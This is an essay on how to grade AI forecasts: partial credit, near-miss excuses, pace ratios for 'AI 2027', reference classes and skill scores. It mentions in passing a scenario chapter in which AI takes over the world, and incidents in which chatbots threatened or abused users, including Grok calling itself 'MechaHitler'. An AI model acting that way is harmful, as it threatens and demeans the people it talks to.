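In Miller's vocabulary, the best forecast becomes the worst, although neither the weather nor the forecasts have changed. Logic alone doesn't favor either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial to us because we define it using "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's words could object to "rainy" for the same reason, since they would define it as "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan".

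The same reversal can happen with ordinary words. Suppose a city approves a tram line in 2021, lays the track in 2022 and carries the first passengers in 2023. Priya predicted 2019, 2020 and 2021, so she got all three dates wrong. Tom predicted 2021, 2021 and 2023, so he got only one wrong. But if we describe the same forecasts by the approval date and the length of each stage, Priya has only one mistake, the approval date, because she correctly expected each stage to take a year. Tom has two, because he expected no wait before the track was laid and a two-year wait after it. Many AI forecasts are also chains of dated steps, and people could reasonably describe them either way.

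One reply to Miller is that some features are more real than others. On this view, heat and rain are real features of the world, and "Minnesotan" is contrived. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we learn which features are genuine from developed science. But we may not know which they are. Suppose we learn only that it rained. In the ordinary vocabulary, "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because the forecasts agree about everything else. In Miller's vocabulary, we couldn't say which was closer. We might one day learn from a science of how technologies develop whether dates or intervals matter more, but we don't have such a science.

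Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In ordinary words, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbors that differ in one feature, but their supposed translations into Miller's words differ in all three. If a possibility is partly defined by its neighbors, these can't be translations. But then two groups of forecasters could watch the same sky and make equivalent predictions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this result as worrying and concludes that a realist has to go back to claiming that some vocabularies really are better.

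A grader can leave this argument unsettled by fixing the list of claims, and the weight of each, before looking at how anyone did. The weights should reflect what the reader needs to know. A café owner on the tram route mainly wants to know when the passengers will arrive, so she might put 60% of the weight on that date and 20% on each of the others. Tom then scores 80% and Priya scores zero. An engineer planning the next line wants to know how long each stage takes, so Priya would be more useful to him. If two reasonable lists give opposite results, the grader should publish both. Without a list, readers get verdicts like "fairly accurate", a phrase from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and have to guess what the grader counted.

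### Right trend, wrong company

The State of AI Report doesn't publish probabilities, but it publishes its rule for partial credit. A prediction is partly right if it had the right direction but failed a specific condition. Examples are the right event at the wrong size, the right trend through the wrong company, and a threshold that events approached but didn't cross. By 2026 the report had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if the partly right predictions get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit.

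The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) usefully prints a reason beside every verdict, so other people can check the grading, which is uneven.

| Year | Prediction | What the authors found | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A major research institution stops publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns | Yudkowsky's institute kept research private by default; OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model | Hit |
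| 2019 | A Google breakthrough in quantum computing leads to at least five start-ups | There was a breakthrough, but only about four start-ups | Partly right |
| 2021 | A small model matches the record of 90.88% on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters | A model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters | Hit |
| 2023 | The authorities investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 American election | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partly right |
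| 2023 | Someone spends over $1 billion training one model | "Not quite yet" | Miss |
| 2024 | Apple's research speeds up personal AI that runs on people's own devices | The trend came, but Apple's research didn't drive it | Miss |

The image-recognition model fell short on both accuracy and size, so under the authors' own rule the prediction was partly right at best. Counting the 2018 prediction as a hit was also generous, because Yudkowsky's institute and OpenAI were mainly worried about dangerous or malicious uses of AI rather than about geopolitics. The two predictions from 2023 were both "not yet", but one got half a point and the other got nothing. The authors were too hard on themselves over Apple, since "the right trend through the wrong company" is one of their own examples of a partly right prediction. If we changed only the image-recognition and Apple verdicts to partly right,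 the half-credit total would stay at 57%, so the inconsistent scoring didn't always favor the authors. The inconsistencies do show that a written rule isn't enough when only the people who made the predictions apply it.

*Why We Were Wrong About Apple* reviews a prediction by the State of AI Report's forecasters, who had seen Apple publish good research on running small AI models efficiently and assumed that good products would follow. Instead, Apple's improved version of its voice assistant, Siri, slipped into 2026, and in January of that year Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to run it. Small models did gain momentum, but it came from models that anyone could download and from new chips in ordinary computers. The forecasters concluded that they had merged two forecasts, one about what would happen and a much harder one about who would make it happen.

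Splitting a partly true prediction into separate claims tells a reader more than awarding it half a point. The Apple prediction then counts as a hit on the trend and a miss on the company. In 2025 the authors predicted that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. When they graded this prediction, the opposition had become a campaign issue, but the November elections were still to come. They called the prediction partly right, but the first claim was a hit and the second was still open.

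But splitting a prediction can also overrate the forecaster. Many people in 2024 expected AI on phones and laptops to improve, making that half of the Apple prediction fairly safe. A forecaster could build a respectable record by attaching a safe trend to every daring guess. Fixing the weights in advance helps, and using probabilities helps more, because a claim that everyone would have put at 95% can do little to distinguish one forecaster from another.

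In July 2026 the forecasters also sorted 59 of their grades by subject. With half credit, they scored 75% on products, adoption and company behavior and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics. They concluded that they were better at predicting technologists than dealmakers and governments. This may be true, but there were only four predictions each on investment and geopolitics, so changing one verdict could move either figure by up to 25 points.

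### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

Forecasters whose predictions fail often say that they were almost right, or that only the timing was off. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock studied these defenses in a project that followed expert predictions for almost twenty years. According to Collins, the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* rated three possible outcomes of a political or economic question by dividing ten points among them. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would gain strength, hold steady or lose power.

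Tetlock went back to some of the experts once the outcomes were known. Those whose predictions had failed were much more willing than the others to say that the event had nearly happened or was still on its way. Someone who had expected Canada to break up, for example, could point out that Quebec voted to stay in 1995 by only about one percentage point. Experts who had been right seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. The experts who relied most on these defenses changed their minds least.

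Tetlock asked experts in advance how much a surprise ought to change their views. He divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. When events surprised them, the foxes changed their views by about 59% of the amount their earlier answers required, and the hedgehogs by 19%. Several of the people who warned early about AI organized much of their thinking around one big idea, so the finding is a reason to check how they responded to their failed predictions, though we can't infer from it how any one of them responded.

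*Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* gives an example from the 1980s. American liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought the Soviet system could be contained but would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way, and conservatives said their own policy had forced the Soviets to change.

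Observers can be biased about near misses too. Roese (2025) reports two experiments with 1,927 Americans, who blamed a president more for an imagined catastrophe, such as a nuclear attack, when it was described as having nearly happened. The effect was stronger among people who opposed the president. The experiments weren't about forecasters, but Yudkowsky's admirers and critics may well disagree in a similar way about which of his predictions came close.

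"Almost right" is sometimes a fair defense. The forecaster should be able to name the small thing that would have had to go differently. She should support this with evidence from someone with no stake in the answer, such as a vote count, rather than with a story about what might have happened. The grader must also treat successes the same way. If a forecaster gets some credit for predicting that a referendum would pass when it failed by one point, she should lose some credit when a referendum she predicted would pass does so by one point.

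The excuse "only the timing was off" is fair when the late event is recognizably the one the forecaster predicted and the delay doesn't undermine the advice that went with it. If the event still hasn't happened, the forecaster also needs to set a new deadline, since otherwise the prediction can never fail. The excuse is fair for the 2018 prediction about chips, because the dispute that arrived by 2022 was much like the one it described. Its authors still counted it as a miss, reasoning that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is the right policy, because a fair excuse can show what a forecaster understood but doesn't change whether the prediction came true.

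Even that excuse doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction, because the AI that came later wasn't the kind he had described, and the delay mattered to donors who had hoped for a result by 2010.

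## Published AI scenarios and how they were graded

Three AI scenarios from the 2020s contain enough dates to be graded year by year. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AI would match people at most mental work. Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both the authors and outsiders have graded these scenarios, sometimes giving the same sentence different grades.

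### Median, most likely path or illustration

How much a late event should count against an author depends on what the author claimed. If an author gives a median date for every event, meaning the event is as likely to come before that date as after it, roughly half the events should come early and half late. A long run of late events then suggests that the author expects things too soon.

The most likely path is more probable than any other story with the same amount of detail, but it may still be very improbable, and its dates can fall well before the forecaster's median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. If she writes a story in which the event happens in 2027, she still thinks there is an 80% chance that it will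 happen later.

An author who offers a scenario as an illustration claims only that something like it could happen, so wrong details count little against the author, and correct ones shouldn't earn full credit.

Kokotajlo first called his 2021 scenario *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each later year as the most plausible continuation, assuming the earlier years had happened as he described. This method produces something closer to a most likely path than to a median future. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly, and he challenged critics to show him an equally detailed scenario they had written in 2021.

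After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo commented on *What 2026 looks like* that in 2021 his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029. The story moved faster than that, and in his unfinished chapter for 2027, AI took over the world. The published part stops just before the story's most extreme prediction, so readers who found it reasonable may not have noticed where it was heading. A grader should add the takeover to the record as an open prediction, using the date of the comment.

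When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster, announced *AI 2027*, they called themselves highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The scenario put an AI that could outperform the best human programmers in March 2027, while Lifland's own median was 2030. Although the two men wrote the same scenario, Kokotajlo's original median will have been wrong and Lifland's right if that AI arrives in 2030.

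*Situational Awareness* is an argument rather than a story. Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithms, and called artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at roughly human level across most mental work, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. That is a weaker claim than calling it probable, but he built his advice around it, so graders have reasonably treated it as something he expected.

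### The 2021 scenario

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo goes through his old predictions with the editor Clara Collier. The table draws on that conversation and on the user and productivity figures given earlier. In this and later tables, "early" means the event came sooner than predicted, and "late" means it came later.

| Year | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
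|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Big AI models earn back their training costs within about a year | OpenAI's yearly revenue passed $2 billion; training runs cost $100 million or more | Right |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse, and the factories ran late | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero did this in 2022, against people who didn't know it was a machine | Early |
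| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger and more about running them longer before they answer | They did | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious, profitable work | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users | Right, but too low |
| 2026 | AI hasn't sped up the growth of world output | No clear effect so far | Right so far |
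| 2026 | The internet splits into political territories, each with its own software | It hasn't | Wrong |

With 2026 nearly over, most of that year's entry can be graded. Its main economic claims have held up well. Kokotajlo also predicted a new chip shortage and a rush of investment in 2026, and both happened, though the old shortage had never ended. The social predictions did much worse. In the scenario, the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin each rule part of the internet, and American Mormons build a conservative network with its own email and payment systems. People on opposite sides still mostly use the same services, although Elon Musk bought Twitter and Donald Trump started Truth Social.

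In early 2025, Kokotajlo suggested half-jokingly that these purchases and start-ups might mean the prediction was "basically on track". By 2026 he was telling Collier that it had failed, and that he had basically missed on AI propaganda too. He added that the propaganda might be as effective as he had predicted without anybody noticing. That is possible, but graders can't credit a prediction for an effect that nobody can detect.

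In the entry for 2026, Kokotajlo also predicted that chatbots would talk about their own feelings, because users would find flat denials boring. He calls this partly right. Companies first trained their chatbots to deny having feelings, and some have since moved away from that, but he now thinks he gave market forces too much weight.

His clearest mistake about how AI would develop was about how agents would be trained. He predicted that useful AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) would emerge around 2025, after companies trained chatbots to play large numbers of games. The agents arrived roughly on time, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He also expected assistants to play video games with their owners, which they don't do. He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic about the business side, since processing a game's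 images is expensive and would bring in little money.

#### An outsider's score

The most systematic grading of the earlier years is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). It lists 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rates 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 completely wrong. (The post gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two groups, which don't match its rows.) The share rated completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Predictions about technology did better than those about society, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate what AI could do.

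The scoring rule came from an earlier study of futurists by the research firm Arb. The grader gives each prediction 0, 1 or 2 for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, then multiplies the two numbers. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, against 2.50 for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose predictions reached much further ahead, by 36 years on average. The rule favors daring forecasters, because a half-right prediction of the highest difficulty earns 5 points, more than the 4 for getting an expert consensus exactly right, and a daring prediction that fails loses no points.

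The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo. One check was clearly too loose. Kokotajlo had predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the grader supported this with a model that had used about a fourteenth as many. A reader suggested xAI's Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, and the grader accepted the correction. The prediction may well be right, but any single model gives only a minimum size for the largest run.

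Graders also disagree about Kokotajlo's claim that companies wouldn't train substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 grading lists it among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it against him because companies did train some bigger models. The claim can be graded either way because "substantially" is vague.

A scenario divided into years often leaves it unclear whether an event starts in a given year or is already under way. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. One was American limits on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 rather than 2024. But Kokotajlo's entry for 2024 says only that the two countries are in a full-scale chip battle "now", which was true that year, so Alexander was stricter than the text requires.

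### Aschenbrenner's essay

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving at the pace of earlier years | It has, according to a grading in mid-2026 | Right so far |
| Investment in AI infrastructure reaches $520 billion in 2026 | Probably more | Right, but too low |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | About $60 billion in March 2026 | Late |
| Models that anyone can download fall far behind | They were about three to six months behind the best | Wrong |
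| AGI arrives by 2027 | Not settled | Open |
| The American government takes charge of building AGI | Not settled | Open |

Admirers cite the investment forecast most often. Matthews compared the forecast $520 billion with a 2026 total that was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion, which is 25% to 35% higher. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion.

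Capital spending by four companies isn't the same as investment in AI infrastructure, though. It includes Amazon's warehouses and computers for ordinary online services, and it leaves out every other company, including all the Chinese ones. The $725 billion is also only planned, and the companies could change their plans. If 72% of it goes to AI, these four companies will reach Aschenbrenner's figure on their own. He was very probably right that spending would be at least that large, but nobody can say how far he undershot until both totals use the same definition.

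The revenue forecast is similarly hard to grade because it could refer to the whole industry or to one company. Jamie Harris called it the clearest miss in *How did Leopold do* (2026), the first two-year evaluation of the essay. A reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially since it wasn't yet April, and Harris agreed that the rating had been harsh. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $108 billion, but neither was near $100 billion alone. The forecast therefore came true at most about a quarter late if it was about the industry, but still hasn't come true if it was about one company.

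The prediction about downloadable models matters more than a late revenue figure, because much of the essay concerns a race between America and China, and a lead is worth less if rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) marked the prediction clearly wrong for that reason. It graded seven others, and found three on track, two open and two too early to judge. It also specified in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which few graders do.

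AI did much of the work in both evaluations. In *How did Leo do*, another posting of his evaluation, Harris says that Claude did the substantive analysis, and the scorecard carries a notice that AI probably wrote more than 30% of its text. The 2025 grading of Kokotajlo's scenario tested an AI grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, without web access. Its correctness scores differed from the human's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030, which could not yet be checked. Models have improved greatly since then, but a reader should still check a few of the verdicts by hand.

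(There is also an audit by Nathan Delisle from June 2025, which went through the essay's calculations one driver of progress at a time. The two-year scorecard praises both it and Harris's evaluation.)

### The 2025 scenario

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming, then its research, and builds superintelligence at the end of 2027. The scenario gives numbers for many of these steps.

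| When | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | The best score was 74.5% | Late |
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI personal assistants, but few people use them | ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 and struggled to attract users | Right |
| June 2025 | The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this in October | Late |
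| Late 2025 | Its revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion | Right |
| Late 2025 | It is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most | Wrong |
| Mid-2026 | China brings its AI projects together under the state | No sign of this by August | Wrong so far |
| 2026 | The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | Anthropic's was running at about $68 billion in the third quarter | Right |
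| Early 2027 | AI is very good at finding unknown security flaws | Anthropic said in spring 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands | Early |

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, graded its own predictions for 2025. It concluded that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. Some of those were easy to get right. The organization admits that its account of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when it was published.

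They were also candid about some failures, though their standards were sometimes vague. They said the leading American companies were within two months of each other, and a reader asked which one was supposed to be in front. The scenario also said there would be no more incidents by 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or abused users unprompted. The authors listed a later incident, in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", as a possible counterexample. They didn't settle whether it counted, because users had partly provoked Grok and the prediction covered only unprompted behavior.

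In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecasts. The project called the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but considered the next section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. It still judged the scenario basically right to put Chinese models about six months behind, and cited a measured gap of about seven months. Another copy of the update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives the gap as about four months and reaches the same verdict. A prediction of six months may deserve to count as correct in both cases, but the project should say how wide a gap it would have counted as a miss.

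Two outsiders reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described progress as weeks behind the scenario rather than months. That lag is larger than it sounds, because the scenario was only five months old at the end of August. Five months of predicted events took six months, which is about 83% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for two years ahead would come about five months late.

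*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by a consultant in Hamburg who has no connection with the scenario's authors, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure was that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were on schedule or better. That share rises to 61% without the nine predictions that weren't yet testable, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. The tracker isn't fully independent, since it uses the authors' own grading as one of its reference points.

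The tracker's most interesting finding is that the dangers seemed to be arriving before the abilities the scenario expected to produce them. Its main example is Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws, which came about a year earlier than predicted, although most of the predicted abilities were late. This makes it hard to describe the whole scenario as running a bit slow.

### How a pace figure works

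To calculate a pace, a grader picks something measurable, finds how long the scenario took to reach a certain level, and divides that by how long the real world took:

pace = predicted time ÷ actual time

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so by this rough measure its value grew at one-third of the scenario's pace.

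The pace can also be used to work out new dates for events that are still ahead. At 65%, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would come after about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). At 70% it would come after about 34 months, and at 90% after about 27. In February the authors calculated that at 65% the passage from automated programming to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

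#### Choosing what to average

The 65% came from averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging across the categories. This method gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave between 75% and 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raised the result.

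Suppose progress runs at 100% of the predicted pace for four predictions about computing power and at 20% for one about test scores. The average is 84% across the five predictions but 60% across the two categories. The authors preferred to average by category because they think computing power is a weaker sign than ability of how close advanced AI is. That is sensible, and they published both results. But the choice matters a great deal, because an event predicted to be 24 months away would take 41 months at 58% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%.

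An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the grading's 80% score for company finances combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which had been behind it. Averaging speeds can also hide delays. Suppose two necessary steps are each due after 24 months, and one runs at twice the predicted pace and the other at half. The average is 125%, which suggests progress is ahead of schedule, but the steps would take 12 and 48 months, and anything that needs both would have to wait for 48.

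#### When the starting point moves

The worst score in the February grading, a pace of 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of software researchers. When the authors wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already helping. METR, a research organization that measures what AI can do, later reported an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. In a reply to readers of the grading, the AI Futures Project said its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for the start of that year.

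The 17% mostly reflects a mistake about the starting point, so it doesn't mean that uplift was growing at a sixth of the predicted rate. Suppose we think a runner is at the five-kilometer mark when she is actually at the three-kilometer mark. If she then runs two kilometers at the speed we expected, she will reach the five-kilometer mark and seem to have made no progress. The true level of uplift is also uncertain. By August 2026, estimates ranged from 1.04 times normal speed, in a later METR study, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff about their own coding.

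A grade can also depend on which version of a prediction is used. METR estimates the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. This length was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario. It was growing at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error and showed much faster growth. The 104% figure is useful for judging the model, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's track records should be judged against the published graph.

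Progress may have sped up between February and August, but part of the increase from 65% to between 70% and 90% could come from changes to the list of predictions. By August the authors had dropped the predictions about test scores for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and those about computing power for late 2025. They had also begun to estimate uplift separately for public and unreleased models.

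#### What a ratio can't show

A pace shows when something happened but not why. Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction about AI agents would get a pace close to 100%, even though he was wrong about how companies would train them. That error would matter to somebody who had taken his advice and invested in video games as training material. There is also no good way to assign a pace to an event that never happens. China's failure to merge its AI projects might be a delay or a permanent miss, and leaving it out of the average makes the scenario look better than it was.

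Projecting a pace forward assumes the ratio of actual to predicted progress will stay the same. So far the graders have checked *AI 2027* only against two years of fairly ordinary growth. In the scenario's third year, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes many times faster. If AI doesn't speed up research that much, superintelligence could be decades late even if progress until then ran at 90% of the predicted pace.

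The authors have also narrowed what could count as a miss. In August 2026 they announced that their new forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their supplementary notes implied the opposite, and they edited those notes to match. If governments slow AI down and it arrives late, the new forecasts will remain untested. Graders shouldn't apply the condition to the older forecasts, because readers in 2025 couldn't have known about it.

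## Choosing whom and what to compare the forecaster with

A success rate of 83% may be less impressive than it sounds. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, teaches scoring with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts, of which 83% are right. It rained on only 105 of the 365 days, so somebody who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. Similarly, we can't tell whether a pace of 65% is good for *AI 2027* until we know how other people's forecasts did.

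Graders need two reference classes, which they often mix up. They need a group of people to see whether the forecaster did better than others, and a group of similar predictions to see how often that kind comes true. Suppose Dana says in January that her town's new library will open by December, and it opens the following spring. If nine in ten public buildings open late, she made a common mistake, but she may still have done worse than her neighbors, who had all read about the delays in the local paper.

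### No class is simply given

Every forecast belongs to many classes. Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate was a prediction of human-level AI, a founder's schedule for his own project, and a young man's plan to change the world. Those classes have different base rates, and we can't tell from the forecast which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes and cycles to work will live to sixty. Smokers his age die sooner than other men, and cyclists die later, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer compares him with, even though it can charge him only one premium.

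The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. An insurer, for example, should look at fifty-year-old smokers who cycle, if there are enough of them. This works for insurers because they have millions of customers, but it works badly for early AI forecasters. The class of self-taught theorists who founded an AI institute and predicted when it would succeed may have only one member. To get enough cases, we have to widen the class and decide which features to ignore.

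The rule also gives no answer when we have figures for two classes but not for their overlap. Suppose that none of 20 predicted dates for human-level AI came true, that founders met 6 of 20 schedules, and that nobody has studied the schedules of AI founders. On the usual reading of Reichenbach, we can't conclude anything about AI founders. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that we can often still reach a reasonable conclusion in such cases. Given these figures, it would be odd to expect most AI founders to meet their dates, even if we can't say how few will.

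Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because any theory of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe has its own version of it. He suggested that we treat every probability as conditional. We would then ask how likely Yudkowsky's forecast was to come true given that it was a forecast of human-level AI, or given that it was a founder's schedule. Each question can have a definite answer, but Hájek conceded that we still have to decide which one to ask.

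The choice of comparison should depend on what the grader wants to know. A donor in 2001 who was considering funding Yudkowsky's team needed to know how often small teams deliver what they promise. A reader in 2026 who is deciding whose forecasts to follow needs to know how Yudkowsky's record compares with those of other forecasters.

### Skill scores

Once we have chosen a comparator, a skill score measures the forecaster against it:

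skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ comparator's score)

A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 is 20% better than someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25, but 25% worse than a panel that scores 0.16. These percentages are skill scores, and anyone who quotes one has to name the comparator. A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 100%, one who only matches the comparator has a skill score of zero, and there is no lower limit.

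The comparator can also be a simple rule. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, cites a study of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that used Laplace's rule of succession. The rule says that if something has happened s times in n tries, the chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If a company has met three of its last four launch dates, the rule gives it a 67% chance of meeting the next one. The Metaculus forecasts beat the rule by an average of 1.25 points over all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than most things, or the site may have chosen harder questions about it.

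One problem with skill scores is that 100% is usually out of reach. Nobody can beat a Brier score of 0.25 on fair coin tosses over the long run, so even the best forecaster shows no skill. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* criticizes skill scores partly for this reason. A low score may reflect an unpredictable subject rather than a poor forecaster.

Dividing by the comparator's score can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance, and her comparator says 60%. The comparator's squared error will be 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The forecaster can expect a skill score of 44% if she says 80%, but 50% if she says 90%, because dividing makes her errors count for less when the comparator does badly. Subtracting one Brier score from the other avoids this. A grader who prefers a percentage can make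 the effect much smaller by adding up the scores for many questions before dividing.

The worst mistake is to pool easy and hard questions, because this can credit a forecaster with skill she doesn't have. Suppose a grader pools 50 predictions that a trend will continue, of which 90% come true, with 50 predictions of breakthroughs, of which 10% come true. A forecaster who knows only those two rates gives every trend a 90% chance and every breakthrough a 10% chance, and her Brier score is 0.09. Half of all the predictions come true, so the grader compares her with someone who always says 50% and calculates her skill as 64%. But she can't tell which trends will continue or which breakthroughs will happen, so her skill is zero when each group is compared with its own base rate.

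Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, made the same point with an imaginary planet that has two islands with different climates. Forecasters there know only each island's usual weather. Pooling the islands made these forecasters seem skillful, and more so the further apart the climates were. The remedy is to compare the forecaster with each group's own base rate.

### Yudkowsky against four groups

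Yudkowsky's early forecasts didn't include probabilities, so we can't calculate a skill score for them, but we can compare his dates, and his claim that AI would matter enormously, with what other people expected.

The general public is the hardest group to compare Yudkowsky with, because most people around 2000 had probably never thought about when human-level AI would arrive. If we count that as a forecast of "not soon", they beat him easily on dates. Someone who gave superhuman AI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2020 has a squared error of 0.0001, while Yudkowsky's is at least 0.49 on either reading of his range. He beats them on importance only if we count their silence as a prediction that AI wouldn't matter, even though someone with no opinion hasn't made a mistake.

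AI researchers are a more natural comparison, but there is little record of what they expected in 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, knew of no survey of experts between 1972 and 2005. The 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when they expected machines with the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 years. So more than half expected such machines by about 2022, and Yudkowsky looks like an ordinary optimist compared with them.

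He looks worse when compared with the researchers of his own day. Muehlhauser has the impression that researchers learned from the field's early failures, and that after about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Most of those working in 2001 would probably have correctly dismissed a date of 2010.

Yudkowsky wasn't especially early about AI's importance, either. By 2000, four decades had passed since the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" of progress and make human work unnecessary.

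#### The same experts in different years

Later forecasters can be judged against better evidence, because Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and 2022. In 2016 she asked 352 of them when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. When Alexander graded the answers in 2023, he counted six milestones that AI reached sooner than the median answer and six that it reached later or had missed. (His table seems to show eight in the second group, but three of those were late by a year or less.) The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander marked as exactly right.

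In the summer of 2022 Grace asked a mostly different group of researchers the same questions, and their forecasts were far worse. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones sooner than they expected and none later. AI had already reached some of these milestones, including beating champions at poker, when the researchers predicted they were years away. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

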